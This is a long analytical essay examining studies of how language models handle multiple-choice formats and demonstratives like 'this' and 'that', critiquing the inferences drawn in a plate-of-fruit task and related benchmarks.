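All of these models are old, and some newer ones do much better, especially when the prompt lets them decline. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) took questions that a model had already answered correctly and consistently, removed the right option, and penalized wrong choices. Gemini 3.0 Flash still chose a wrong option 9.1% of the time, GPT-5-mini 12.8% and GPT-4.1-nano 45.5%. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026), the instructions allowed "none" as an answer, yet eleven models chose a wrong option 12% to 97.5% of the time. The best models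 now do this less often, but it is still common enough that a chosen option does not prove the model considered it correct.

### "None of the above"

Adding "None of the above" gives the model an explicit way to reject the list. In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 28 models on MMLU questions in three forms. The average score was 73.8% on the original questions and 67.4% when "None of the above" replaced a wrong option. When it replaced the right option, and so became the right answer, the average fell to 35.0%. DeepSeek-V3 scored highest in that condition, at 65.7%, down from 90.8%.

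Accuracy fell least on mathematics questions. Tam and colleagues suggest that a model calculates the answer first and then looks for it among the options, so it can detect when the answer is missing. In a subject like business ethics, it has to compare the options, and one of them always ranks highest. This fits the least-wrong hypothesis well.

However, some of the altered questions may have been faulty. The researchers used GPT-4o to classify which questions could take "None of the above", and its classifications matched people's on only 72.4% of a sample of 200. If "a fetus" is removed from a question about stages of development, "an embryo" may be a reasonable second choice. The researchers tried to exclude such cases, but probably missed some.

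Elhady and colleagues took more care over this. They replaced a random option in each question from six benchmarks, but left a question unchanged if more than one of its options was defensible. Eighteen open-weight models still lost about 12 points on average. This is roughly consistent with the larger drop that Tam and colleagues found, though the two experiments used different models and questions. With four options, a random replacement removes the right answer only a quarter of the time, so Tam and colleagues' averages imply a loss of 0.25 × 38.8 + 0.75 × 6.4, or about 14.5 points.

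Models are much less likely to choose "None of the above" when the wrong options are attractive. In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026), models chose it for 93% to 100% of lists that contained only random wrong options, but for 7% to 37% of lists from a dataset of cases before the European Court of Human Rights. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) found that when "None of the above" was correct, the small model Qwen2.5-7B chose it only 3.2% of the time and chose a well-known name 67.5% of the time.

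Models can also learn to choose "None of the above." After Tam and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on questions with that option, its score rose from 28.5% to 57.7% when the option was right, but fell from 64.1% to 54.7% when it was wrong. The training seems to have made the model more likely to choose the option in general, as well as better at telling when it applies.

### "All of the above"

These results are compatible with the models' frequent choice of "All of the above" in the plate task, even though that option and "None of the above" both refer to the rest of the list. A model has to reject every listed option to choose "None of the above", but it only has to accept them all to choose "All of the above", which should be easier for a model that rejects wrong options poorly.

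It is harder to establish whether models choose "All of the above" too often on ordinary benchmarks. In an appendix, Tam and colleagues added it as a fifth option to questions with one right answer, so that it was always wrong. The models' scores with and without the extra option correlated at 0.990, and Tam and colleagues concluded that models are generally robust against it.

The correlation does not support that conclusion. Suppose three models score 90%, 70% and 50% on the original questions, and when "All of the above" is added, each chooses it on a fifth of the questions it used to get right. Their scores fall to 72%, 56% and 40%. The correlation between the two sets of scores is exactly 1, even though the new option cut every model's score by a fifth. A high correlation means only that the option did not reduce some models' scores by a much larger proportion than others'.

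Even an unchanged score would not show whether "All of the above" is a default option, one that a model chooses often whatever the question's content. A model that used to answer 30% of questions wrong could choose "All of the above" on all of those instead, and its score would stay at 70%. Tam and colleagues do not report how often each model chose "All of the above", so their result neither supports nor contradicts the idea that it is a default option.

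### Several right answers

Most benchmarks have one right answer per question, but the plate task has two expected answers. *SATA-BENCH* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) consists of 1,604 "select all that apply" questions, each with at least two right answers, on subjects from news to biomedicine. An answer counts as an exact match only if it includes every right option and no wrong one.

Of 27 models, OpenAI's o3 had the best score, 41.8%. Of the options it selected, 87.5% were right, so wrong selections were not its main problem. Nearly all the models selected too few options. Llama 3.1 70B left out about one per question on average, and even the best model selected the right number less than half the time.

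Xu and colleagues then tried several changes with three of the models:

| What the models received | Exact match (%) |
|---|---|
| The standard prompt | 33.0 |
| An instruction to examine each option separately | 30.5 |
| The average number of right answers in the whole benchmark | 27.3 |
| The number of right answers to the question at hand | 54.0 |
| Separate questions with one right answer each, all of which had to be answered correctly | 45.5 |

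The models scored 21 points higher when told how many options to choose, which suggests that they often ranked the options sensibly but chose the wrong number of them. The least-wrong hypothesis predicts this difficulty, although being told the number also improves scores from guessing.

Xu and colleagues suspect that the cause is training and testing on questions with one right answer, but they did not test this. Their prompts told the models that every question had at least two right answers, so their results don't show what happens when a prompt's wording calls for only one. The experiment by Góral and colleagues gives the best indication, since "Respond solely with A or B" was enough to suppress objections that some of the models could easily make. A request for "the answer" or "the letter" could plausibly have a similar effect on a model that would otherwise select two options. "All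 of the above" would then let the model cover several options with a single choice, but SATA-BENCH provides no evidence that models use it that way.

### Do people do the same?

Some of these failures closely resemble human ones. Tam and colleagues cite an experiment by DiBattista and colleagues in which students' average score fell from 61.4% to 41.8% when "None of the above" was the right answer. The models' scores fell more. Students who don't know an answer also eliminate options and guess from the rest, which Balepur and colleagues compare to how the models answered without seeing the question.

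People also selected too few options in SATA-BENCH. The non-experts Xu and colleagues tested left out 0.6 options per question on average and reached only 17.9% exact match, well below the best models. This does not mean the models are better readers in general, because the questions averaged nearly 2,500 words and a person may skim a text that long.

Góral and colleagues gave 50 people 27 ordinary questions and three with no right option. On average, participants noticed 2.02 of the three, and 14 of them noticed none. The paper's conclusion that over 80% struggled cannot be right. An average of 2.02 across 50 people is 101 in total, so the 36 who noticed any must have noticed 101 out of a possible 108. At least 29 people therefore noticed all three, and at most 42% missed any. People do sometimes accept a question with no right option, but most of these participants didn't, whereas GPT-4o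 accepted every one.

"All of the above" raises a different problem in exams, because students can answer correctly with only partial knowledge. A student who recognises two of three options as true can usually choose it without knowing anything about the third, and a student who knows that one option is false can rule it out. Tam and colleagues note that its use is controversial in advice to exam writers. Students may also favour it when guessing because they think a teacher is more likely to include it when it is true. Models trained on many exams could have learned to favour it too, but this is conjecture, and supporting it would require evidence about how often the option is right in their training data.

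Another comparison comes from surveys, where some respondents settle for an acceptable answer instead of working out the best one. In 1991 the psychologist Jon Krosnick called this "satisficing", a term he took from the economist Herbert Simon. Krosnick argued that people do this more when a question is difficult and when they have less ability or motivation to answer it well. They may take the first reasonable option, agree with whatever the question asserts, or say that they don't know.

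Models resemble such respondents in that their answers measurably depend more on the format when the question is hard for them. Ok and colleagues found this for the order of the options. Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, analysed 189 models' answers to 31,554 questions with a statistical model that includes a preference for certain positions and, separately, a fallback that depends on difficulty. This statistical model predicted new answers more accurately than conventional models of test answers did.

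Satisficing saves effort, but nothing in these experiments shows that a language model answers carelessly for that reason. More reasoning, the nearest equivalent to more effort, also has inconsistent effects. It made models far more likely to object to two wrong sums, but in WiCkeD it hardly reduced the average loss on the MMLU-based questions. In the later experiment by Balepur and colleagues, when the question was withheld, it raised scores in only 15 of 36 cases. Góral and colleagues suggest that models learn to accept bad options from the people who rate their answers during training, which would make the resemblance more than a coincidence, but they did not test this.

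The comparison alone doesn't explain the plate task either. People in that task almost never chose "All of the above", even though they had a confusing question, little reason to try hard and the same four options.

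## Does choosing "All of the above" show that a model does not understand "this" and "that"?

Wang, Chersoni and Huang treat the models' frequent choice of option 4 as their main evidence that the models lack the contrast between "this" and "that". Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. For any one speaker, near and far exclude each other. The same plate cannot be both "this plate" and "that plate".
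2. Option 4 includes the near plate and the far plate, so anyone who chooses it denies that they exclude each other.
3. People understand the words, and they avoid option 4 even when they are unsure of the answer.
4. So a model that keeps choosing option 4 does not understand the contrast.

The first premise is good enough for this purpose. English speakers sometimes use "that" for something right in front of them, but most people treat "this" and "that" as opposites when the speaker wants one of several plates on the table. The third premise has strong support. Even when the demonstrative and the pronoun conflicted ("that cup of mine"), English speakers chose option 4 in only two of 800 answers.

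The second premise is the problem. Wang and colleagues asked which plates are left, and two plates at opposite ends of a table can both be left. Near and far exclude each other only as descriptions of a single plate, the one Ava wants someone to eat. If the question had been "Which plate did Ava mean?", an answer that included both ends would suggest that the answerer had missed the contrast. The same answer doesn't suggest that when the question is which plates are left.

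### What each answer implies

If each answer is a complete list of what remains, it implies the following about what is gone:

| Answer | Still on the table | Gone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | near Ava, middle | the plate near Irie |
| 2 and 3 | near Irie, middle | the plate near Ava |
| 1 and 2 | near Ava, near Irie | the middle plate |
| 3 | middle | both end plates |
| 4 | all three | nothing |

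Option 4 implies that nobody ate anything, so choosing it doesn't show which plate the answerer thought Ava meant. Someone who thinks she meant the middle plate and answers "1 and 2" has picked an unlikely referent but reasoned correctly from it.

A model that does not distinguish "this" from "that" might interpret "that plate" as covering both ends, in which case it would remove both and answer "3". GPT-5.1 never gave that answer to the English questions with only a demonstrative, and three of the other models gave it once or twice each in 200 answers. Only Qwen3 Max gave it more often, 20 times, nearly always when Irie was the speaker. If a model without this distinction instead could not determine which end "that" refers to, it would remove one at random and be wrong about half the time.

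The answers that name only one end of the table, with or without the middle plate, test this second possibility. GPT-5.1 gave 120 such answers and named the expected end in all of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 100 and also named the expected end every time. Each question came up ten times, so these answers cover at least 12 and 10 different questions respectively. A model that chose an end by one coin toss per question would have less than a one in a thousand chance of matching either result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 named the expected end in 92 of 105 answers, DeepSeek V3.1 in 28 of 37, and Qwen3 Max in 11 of 18.

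People scored only 73% by the same count, but they nearly always chose one end, whereas a model can avoid the hard questions by choosing option 4. GPT-5.1's higher score therefore doesn't mean that it understands the words better than people do. Still, it is very hard to see how GPT-5.1 and Gemini could have given these answers without any grasp of the contrast.

### Is a cautious strategy itself the failure?

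Wang and colleagues answered the objection about caution by arguing that needing a safe fallback is already a failure. They added that people don't combine incompatible options even when uncertain.

This reply is right that the models answered differently from people, and that a person unsure about "that plate" would normally pick the likelier one. But it again assumes that the plates in option 4 are incompatible. It also assumes that a model with the contrast would always use it, so a model that fails to use it must not have it.

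Cognitive scientists have resisted that second assumption since 1965, when the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence from performance. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define performance as how well a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who knows the material but panics in the exam has the competence but performs badly. Researchers routinely accept that a model can do well on a test without the relevant competence. Millière and Rathkopf complain that the reverse is rarely considered, and call this mistake "auxiliary oversight" because it overlooks the other things a model needs to pass a test. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise warns that failing a single test does not prove that a capacity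 is absent, and lists output constraints among the possible causes of failure.

These other demands can lower a model's score. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) compared easier and harder ways of testing the same abilities. One way to test grammar is to ask a model which of two sentences is better and have it reply "1" or "2". Another is to check whether it assigns a higher probability to "every child has studied" than to "every child have studied", which requires no explicit judgment. The more demanding methods gave lower scores across four kinds of task. The gap was largest for small models with little training data, so this result is weaker evidence that task demands explain GPT-5.1's answers than it would be for a much smaller model.

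People and models got different instructions for the plate task. This matters because Wang and colleagues could reply that people coped with the same demands. The survey asked people to "select the answers" that felt most appropriate, and nearly all of them gave two, so they evidently knew they could. Millière and Rathkopf describe an earlier comparison in which this kind of mismatch determined the result. People had beaten language models on sentences with several clauses nested inside one another, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had received none. When another researcher gave models a few examples first, the models did as well as people or better.

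Anyone can excuse any failure by supposing that a hidden competence lies behind it. To be taken seriously, they have to name the demand that got in the way and predict what happens without it. Ordinary caution is a poor candidate, because option 4 is certain to be wrong. Someone who knew that one of the end plates was gone, but not which, could safely answer "3", since the middle plate is left either way. Two better candidates are the format of the answer and a habit of covering every possibility.

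### Too little or too much

The expected answer to every question is two numbers. The models were told to reply in the form "The answer is: 1, 2, 3, 4" with a brief reason. This could mean either that a model may list several numbers or that it should choose one of the four. The phrase "which ones" in the question favors the first reading, but "the answer" is singular, and most multiple-choice questions that end in "All of the above" require a single choice.

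A model that limits itself to one number cannot give the expected answer. It can name one of the two remaining plates and leave out the other, or choose option 4, which includes a plate that is gone. Xu and colleagues found that models tend to select too few options, even when told that at least two are correct.

The clearest sign of this is how Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered the Chinese questions with only a pronoun. When Ava says "my cup", the cup near her is removed, leaving cups 2 and 3. The same cup is removed when Irie says "your cup". Claude answered "2" all 50 times in both cases. These answers are incomplete but true, and Claude can't have been naming the cup that someone took, because that would have been "1". Across the four versions of these questions, 98% of its answers were a single number, even though the Chinese question uses a plural word for "which". In English the figure was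 22.5%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

Gemini's English answers to its own "that" look similar. It gave the expected "1 and 3" in only 10% of cases. Otherwise it gave a single number, either "1" (48%), which leaves out option 3, or option 4 (42%), which includes too much.

But the format cannot be the whole explanation. Under the same instruction, GPT-5.1 answered "2 and 3" to 72% of the English questions with its own "this", so it did not always take the task to require one number. Also, a model restricted to one number still has to choose between including too little and including too much. In Chinese, Claude gave a single number almost as often for demonstratives (96.5%) as for pronouns, but it chose option 4 in 53% of its answers to demonstratives and only 5% of its answers to pronouns. Something about the demonstratives made Claude more likely to include too much rather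 than too little.

A model may choose "All of the above" because it is uncertain about the referent. In *It Depends*, Ellinger and Groh (2025) gave five models short conversations that mentioned, for example, a helicopter, an owl and a drum, then asked "Why can it fly?", where "it" could be the helicopter or the owl. The models tended to commit to one or answer for both, and they seldom asked which one the user meant. About 78% of their responses, averaged over models and five languages, contained no hedge or request for clarification. In a related experiment, *Overinformative Question Answering by Humans and Machines* (2023), people preferred to name the available option closest to the request, while most of the text-generating models were more likely to list all the options.

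In a conversation, it is reasonable to answer for both the helicopter and the owl, and Ellinger and Groh counted this as correct. In the plate task, a model that is unsure which plate Ava meant cannot give a separate answer for each possibility. "All of the above" may be the closest option, since each plate could be left, depending on what she meant. That answer is still wrong, because the three plates cannot all be left at once, but the mistake would be in how the model reported its uncertainty.

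Ellinger and Groh also found that such habits can change without the model learning anything about the referents. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer good responses to ambiguous questions, using only questions about flying. On questions about other properties, its share of acceptable responses rose from 13% to 96%. But none of their models was tested on the plate task, and the habits varied widely. In English, GPT-4o answered outright in only 30% of the ambiguous conversations and otherwise mostly hedged or asked for clarification.

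### "My plate" and "your plate"

The questions with only a pronoun test the rest of the task without the demonstratives. "Eat my plate of fruit" has the same format and requires the same steps as "Eat this plate of fruit", except for the contrast between near and far. The answerer still has to keep track of who is speaking and assume that the plate near Ava is hers. If models choose option 4 because they don't understand "this" and "that", they should stop choosing it when neither word appears.

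The following averages are calculated from the paper's tables for English and do not appear in the paper itself. They weight the four versions of a question equally, and each model's figure is based on 200 answers.

| | Option 4, "this"/"that" (%) | Option 4, "my"/"your" (%) | Expected answer, "this"/"that" (%) | Expected answer, "my"/"your" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.3 | 1.1 | 71.1 | 87.1 |
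| GPT-5.1 | 33 | 20.5 | 48 | 49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39 | 11.5 | 38.5 | 64.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48 | 48.5 | 31 | 38 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 46 | 28 | 9 | 11 |
| Qwen3 Max | 80 | 9.5 | 5.5 | 54 |

Wang and colleagues noticed that models kept choosing option 4 and "1 and 2" in the control questions, and took this as further evidence that the models don't understand near and far. That inference fails for the questions with only a pronoun, because a wrong answer about "my plate" cannot show that a model misunderstands "this plate".

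No single explanation fits all five models. Gemini chose option 4 equally often with and without a demonstrative, so in English the cause must lie elsewhere in the task. (In Chinese its rate fell from 35% to 20%, so demonstratives may have contributed there.)

Qwen3 Max and Claude showed the opposite pattern. With pronouns, both gave the expected answer more than half the time, so they could work out which two plates would be left if one were removed and give that answer in the required format. Their trouble was largely with the demonstratives. This is the best evidence in the paper for its conclusion, although Wang and colleagues don't present it that way. Even so, a model might not connect "this" with near and "that" with far, or it might make the connection but not treat the word as enough to settle which plate the speaker meant. The second explanation seems more likely for Claude, which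 chose the expected end in 92 of the 105 cases where it named an end. Qwen3 Max did so in 11 of 18, which doesn't favor either explanation.

GPT-5.1 chose option 4 somewhat less often with pronouns but did no better overall. More answers of "3" offset much of the decrease, and it gave that answer to 42% of the questions in which Ava says "your plate". The middle plate remains in that case, so "3" is another true but incomplete answer.

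DeepSeek hardly ever gave the expected answer to either kind of question. Its share of "1 and 2" answers rose from 34% with demonstratives to 45.5% with pronouns. This is further evidence that it was not interpreting the speaker's words as referring to the middle plate, because it would be strange to call that plate "my plate" when another is right beside the speaker. More probably, DeepSeek inferred that one plate was gone but not which one.

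### When the two cues agree or conflict

In the other control questions, a demonstrative and a pronoun either agree ("this plate of mine") or conflict. If Ava says "that plate of mine", the pronoun points to the plate near her, which would leave 2 and 3, and the demonstrative points to the far one, which would leave 1 and 3. These are the English averages, again computed from the published tables:

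| | Option 4, cues agree (%) | Option 4, cues conflict (%) | Cues conflict: pair that fits the pronoun (%) | Cues conflict: pair that fits the demonstrative (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.8 | 0.3 | 76.5 | 19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 30 | 41.5 | 11.5 | 23.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.5 | 34 | 47.5 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.5 | 51 | 20.5 | 8.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 29.5 | 24.5 | 18.5 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 Max | 30.5 | 34 | 33.5 | 4.5 |

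The paper reports that models, like people, tend to follow the pronoun when the cues conflict. Four of them do, but GPT-5.1 followed the demonstrative twice as often as the pronoun in English. It could not have done so if it ignored the difference between "this" and "that". Its interpretation of "that plate of mine" is odd, since most English speakers would take the phrase to mean the speaker's own plate, but this mistake is the opposite of the one Wang and colleagues describe. In Chinese, GPT-5.1 nearly always followed the pronoun.

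Claude, GPT-5.1 and Gemini all chose option 4 more often when the cues conflicted than when the cues agreed. A habit of covering every possibility would produce this pattern, because conflicting cues make the referent less certain. But the increases for GPT-5.1 and Gemini are only about ten percentage points, which could come from two of the 20 questions, and DeepSeek's rate fell slightly.

Qwen3 Max is the most puzzling case. Its share of option 4 rose from 9.5% to 30.5% when the question added a demonstrative that agreed with the pronoun, which ought to have helped or made no difference. About four fifths of the increase came from the version in which Ava says "this plate of mine" in English. Qwen chose option 4 for 78% of those questions, compared with 12% when she says "my plate". With the Chinese equivalent of "this plate of mine", Qwen gave the expected answer every time. So the word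 "this" affected Qwen's English answers even when the pronoun had already settled the referent. A failure to tell near from far doesn't explain this effect, because the model could have ignored "this" and answered as it did for "my plate".

### Five prompts and a discrepancy

Before the main test, Wang and colleagues compared five prompts on 20 questions, with three runs of each. Only the last prompt, which they went on to use, included the instruction about the form of the reply. If that instruction caused the models to choose option 4, they should choose it less often without it. The table gives the percentage of English answers that were option 4, with the average for demonstratives from the main test in the last column:

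| | Question alone | Worked example first | "Think step by step" | Role of a household robot | Final prompt | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 48.3 | 43.3 | 48.3 | 66.7 | 68.3 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.3 | 48.3 | 46.7 | 43.3 | 68.3 | 39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.7 | 20 | 13.3 | 15 | 6.7 | 48 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 41.7 | 45 | 40 | 51.7 | 36.7 | 46 |
| Qwen3 Max | 46.7 | 35 | 31.7 | 43.3 | 45 | 80 |

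The instruction made little difference on average. The models chose option 4 in 42% of their answers when given only the question and 45% with the final prompt, although GPT-5.1's rate rose by 20 points. A worked example lowered the average only to 38%. Wang and colleagues don't print the example, but if it resembled the other questions, its answer had two numbers, which would have indicated that two were allowed. The small drop is the strongest evidence against the single-answer explanation, but it doesn't rule it out, because even the question alone looks like a test with one right choice, and no prompt stated that the model could select several.

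The last two columns show a more serious problem. The models and the prompt are the same in both, but the rates differ for all five models. Gemini chose option 4 in 6.7% of its answers in the comparison and in 36% to 58% in the main test, depending on the version of the question. Its rate was the lowest of the five in the comparison and the second highest in the main test. GPT-5.1 tied for the highest rate in the comparison and had the lowest in the main test.

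The discrepancy might be due to different questions. The paper says only that the comparison used a "balanced subset" of 20 from the original dataset. Exactly 20 of the English questions have only a demonstrative, and if the subset was those 20, the questions were identical. If it instead mixed the four kinds of cue, the discrepancy is still hard to explain. In the main test, Gemini chose option 4 between 30% and 62% of the time in each of the 16 English combinations of cue and version, so no mixture of typical questions would bring its share down to 7%. The subset would have to consist mostly of scenarios in which Gemini happened not to choose option 4.

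DeepSeek never answered "1 and 2" in 300 English answers under the five prompts, but it did so 12% to 60% of the time in each of the 16 combinations in the main test. Random variation is not a plausible cause of the difference, since repeated runs in the main test usually differed by only a few points. The models' settings may have changed between the two experiments, or one of the tables may contain errors.

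GPT-5.1 presumably did not learn or forget the meaning of "that" between the comparison and the main test. If the rate at which it chooses option 4 can differ by 35 points for some other reason, that rate is a poor measure of whether it understands the word. The discrepancy also weakens any conclusion from the pronoun questions, which come from the main test and which nobody has repeated.

### The missing control

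None of the 80 English questions states which plate the speaker wants. An instruction such as "Eat the plate of fruit near Irie" would keep the same scene, removal, options and form of reply, but leave nothing to interpret. The pronoun questions come close, but answering them still requires assuming that people own what is next to them.

If Gemini kept choosing option 4 about half the time, its errors in the plate task would have nothing to do with demonstratives. If Qwen3 Max and Claude almost stopped choosing it, as their results with pronouns suggest they would, the demonstratives would be the cause. A further question, such as "Which plate did Ava mean?", would then be needed to determine whether those two models failed to distinguish "this" from "that" or were uncertain which plate she meant. Without these controls, the results show that the five models often reported three plates where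 only two could be left, and that the contrast between "this" and "that" still influenced the answers of at least two of them.

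## Is the difficulty with the words, with space or with another person's viewpoint?

A model can misinterpret "Eat that plate of fruit" in at least three ways. It may lose track of where the plates are. It may know where they are but judge near and far from the wrong side of the table. Or it may get the positions and the speaker right and still not connect "that" with the far plate. Every question in the plate task requires all three steps, so a wrong answer doesn't show which one failed. Other studies remove one of the steps or give the model the result of that step.

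*Using Perspectival Words Is Harder Than Vocabulary Words for Humans* (Dong, Luo and colleagues, 2026), from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, is the most informative of these studies. It compared people to seven vision-language models, which take images as well as text.

### Choosing what the speaker says

In the main task, a boy and a girl stand on opposite sides of a table with four identical objects on it. One of them is speaking, and one of them is looking at an object, which signals a preference for it. The answerer plays the speaker and chooses among "I prefer this one", "I prefer that one", "You prefer this one" and "You prefer that one". If the boy is speaking and the girl is looking at the object nearest to the boy, the right answer is "You prefer this one". The preferred object is always either the nearest to the speaker or the farthest away, and random guessing would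 be right 25% of the time.

Two easier tasks use similar scenes. One replaces the demonstratives with "mine" and "yours", and each object belongs to the person it is next to. In the other, the four objects are all different and the answerer only has to choose the right name, such as "the boat".

The drawings shown to people had a speech bubble beside the speaker and a line from someone's eyes to the object. The models did poorly on these drawings (GPT-4o identified the right object only 38% of the time), so the researchers made a second version for them that marked the object with a green square. The prompt also stated who was speaking, who was looking and which of the two the object was close to. With this version, the models identified the object, the speaker and the person looking at least 90% of the time.

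Each task had its own group of 120 English speakers, and each model answered 6,144 questions per task. These are the percentages of right answers:

| | Names | Possessives | Demonstratives |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99.8 | 93.4 | 83.0 |
| Best model | close to people | 85.7 (Llama 4 Scout) | 70.2 (GPT-4o) |

Another 100 people did all three tasks and had almost the same scores. The order of difficulty was the same for five of the seven models as it was for people. The other two did unusually badly with names, mainly because they confused "I" and "you".

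The four smallest models scored near 25% on demonstratives. A model that always answered "I prefer this one" would also score 25%, so we can learn little from these results about how the models interpreted the words. For the larger models, a more useful comparison is 50%, the expected score for a model that always got "I" or "you" right but guessed randomly between "this" and "that". GPT-4o scored above 50%, so it must have made some use of the contrast.

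All seven models are now out of date. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the next largest models, Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 3, date from 2025. The prompt also required the models to give only the sentence, without explanation.

### Near the speaker, but "that one"

Dong and colleagues conclude that the models are limited in perspective-taking and spatial reasoning. But a control experiment in their appendix makes spatial reasoning an unlikely cause of the difficulty. They asked the models, "Is the object close to you as the speaker?" GPT-4o was right 91.4% of the time, and the other six models were right between 96.9% and 100% of the time. Even models that were near chance on the demonstratives answered this question perfectly.

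Dong and colleagues use this result to argue that the scenes were clear enough, but it also counts against their conclusion. A model that correctly identifies that it is playing the boy and that the object is close to him has taken the right viewpoint and done all the spatial reasoning the task requires. The only step left is to call a close object "this one".

The appendix doesn't include the full prompt for the control question. If that prompt contained the sentence about who the object was close to, a model could answer by matching "the boy" in one sentence with "the boy" in another. That would make the question very easy, but the main task's prompt contained the same sentence, so the models had the same information when they chose the demonstrative.

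A better objection is that the control question requires one choice and the main task two, since in the main task the model must also choose between "I" and "you". But the possessive task also requires two choices, and its prompt is nearly the same, except that the object belongs to the boy instead of being close to him. Llama 4 Scout scored 85.7% on the possessive task and at most 70.2% on demonstratives, so the double choice can't explain the difference of at least 15.5 points.

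So the models' extra difficulty with demonstratives seems to lie in the link between "close to the speaker" and "this". But people also lost 10.4 points between the two tasks, so most of Llama's loss might have the same cause as theirs. The link is also looser in English than the scoring allows for. English speakers do say "that" of things within reach, as they did in the memory game, whereas nobody calls their own cup "yours". A model that used "that" as a neutral word would lose points here without misunderstanding anything. Calling the farthest of four objects "this one" would be a much clearer mistake. Dong and colleagues report how often the models chose the wrong demonstrative, but they don't report the two kinds of error separately.

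Another of their experiments confirms that people interpret "that" loosely. A hundred people read sentences such as "You prefer this one" and rated how likely the speaker was to mean each of the four objects. With "mine" and "yours", they rated the correct person's objects high and the others low. With "this", the ratings fell steeply with distance from the speaker. With "that", the ratings were highest for the far objects but differed less between the middle and the far end.

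### Taking the cues away

Dong and colleagues based their diagnosis on experiments that removed parts of the prompt or the picture. They did not test people under these conditions, so the results show what the models relied on but not whether people would rely on the same things.

To remove the viewpoint, Dong and colleagues told the model that it was playing "someone in the scene" instead of the boy or the girl. The prompt still named the speaker and the person looking. GPT-4o, Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 3 did clearly worse, while the four small models hardly changed. The researchers take this to mean that the three larger models keep track of the viewpoint and the small ones do not. This is plausible for the larger models, but the small models were already close to chance on demonstratives, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

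Dong and colleagues also deleted the sentence about who the object was close to and left the picture unchanged. Only GPT-4o got clearly worse at demonstratives. In the possessive task, by contrast, every model did worse when the prompt no longer named the owner. They suggest that nearness is harder to put into words than ownership because it is a matter of degree. But the deleted sentence stated plainly which of two people the object was close to. Telling Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 3 that the object was close to the speaker did not noticeably help them choose "this". They may already have been able to see the object's position in the picture, or its position may have had little influence on the word they chose.

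In a third version, every object had a green square, so the picture no longer showed which one was meant. This made almost no difference. Dong and colleagues infer that the models rely more on language than on vision, but the remaining text was enough to answer the question, so a person wouldn't have needed the picture either.

When they removed both the sentence and the squares, accuracy fell much further, because nothing indicated which of the four identical objects on the table the boy or girl was looking at. Even a perfect answerer could only have guessed between "this" and "that".

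### Shorter prompts

Three reworded prompts were supposed to check that the results did not depend on one formulation. These are the percentages of right answers on demonstratives, next to those for the control question:

| | "Is the object close to you?" | Scene described first | Condensed prompt | Simplest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.4 | 63.3 | 47.5 | 53.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2 | 44.4 | 54.7 | 37.6 |
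| Gemma 3 | 100 | 48.0 | 49.0 | 31.2 |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 96.9 | 31.9 | 24.3 | 27.7 |
| InternVL2.5 4B | 100 | 23.7 | 22.0 | 24.7 |
| Ovis2 8B | 100 | 24.2 | 24.6 | 23.3 |
| Ovis2 4B | 100 | 23.6 | 26.2 | 28.8 |

The three larger models always did best on names and worst on demonstratives, whichever prompt was used, but their scores varied more than the researchers suggest when they call the results consistent across prompts. GPT-4o fell from 70.2% with the original prompt to 47.5% with the condensed one, below what it would get by choosing the pronoun correctly and guessing the demonstrative at random.

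All three prompts, as printed, leave out the sentence about who the object is close to, which explains part of the drop. They therefore remove the spatial cue as well as changing the wording. But although all three leave out the same sentence, each of the three larger models' results still varied by 16 to 18 points between prompts. That is more than the 12.8-point gap between GPT-4o and people in the main experiment, so with another wording, that gap might have been considerably smaller or larger.

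### Instructions and worked examples

One way Dong and colleagues then tried to help the three larger models was to list what the choice depended on: who is speaking, whose preference it is, and who owns the object or is close to it. This brought all three models near the human level on possessives, but only GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout improved on demonstratives, and not by much. Most of that improvement came from fewer mistakes with "I" and "you", while mistakes with "this" and "that" persisted.

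Reminding the models whose preference it was helped them choose the pronoun, but reminding them who was close to the object did not help them choose between "this" and "that". This is the best evidence in the study that viewpoint and demonstratives are separate problems. Dong and colleagues again blame spatial reasoning, but the second reminder gave the models the spatial answer. It did not include the rule that "this" is for close objects and "that" for distant ones, and the study did not test the models with that rule added. If a model still failed, it would be having trouble applying a stated instruction. If it succeeded, it would have been missing the link between nearness and the word.

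The main description in the printed prompt for demonstratives also states that the object belongs to someone, which looks like a leftover from the possessive task. According to the paper, the prompts encouraged step-by-step reasoning, but the printed ones call for a single sentence from the options. So the experiment doesn't show how well the models would have done if they could reason before answering.

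The other approach was to show four solved examples, one for each answer. This helped GPT-4o with possessives but made Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 3 worse. With demonstratives, only Gemma 3 improved, and only slightly. The text of the examples stated who was speaking, who was looking and what the speaker said, but it didn't mention distance. The researchers could have stated in a sentence that distance was what mattered. Instead, a model had to work this out from four pictures, which is difficult.

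Dong and colleagues are more careful in their limitations section than in their abstract. There they write that the results show only a difficulty in combining the cues, not a general deficit in perspective-taking or pragmatics (the use of context to work out what someone means).

Their task also requires less perspective-taking than the plate task. The answerer always plays the speaker, so "this" means close to the answerer's own character. The other person is mentioned only as "you". The answerer never has to work out what "this one" means when the person across the table says it.

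### Accuracies of about two percent

*This One or That One?* (Wang, Chersoni and Huang, 2026), a picture-based study from the same team as the plate task, tested whether vision-language models could identify what a demonstrative referred to. According to its abstract, accuracy was around 1.83% in English and 2.33% in Chinese when the task required a change of viewpoint.

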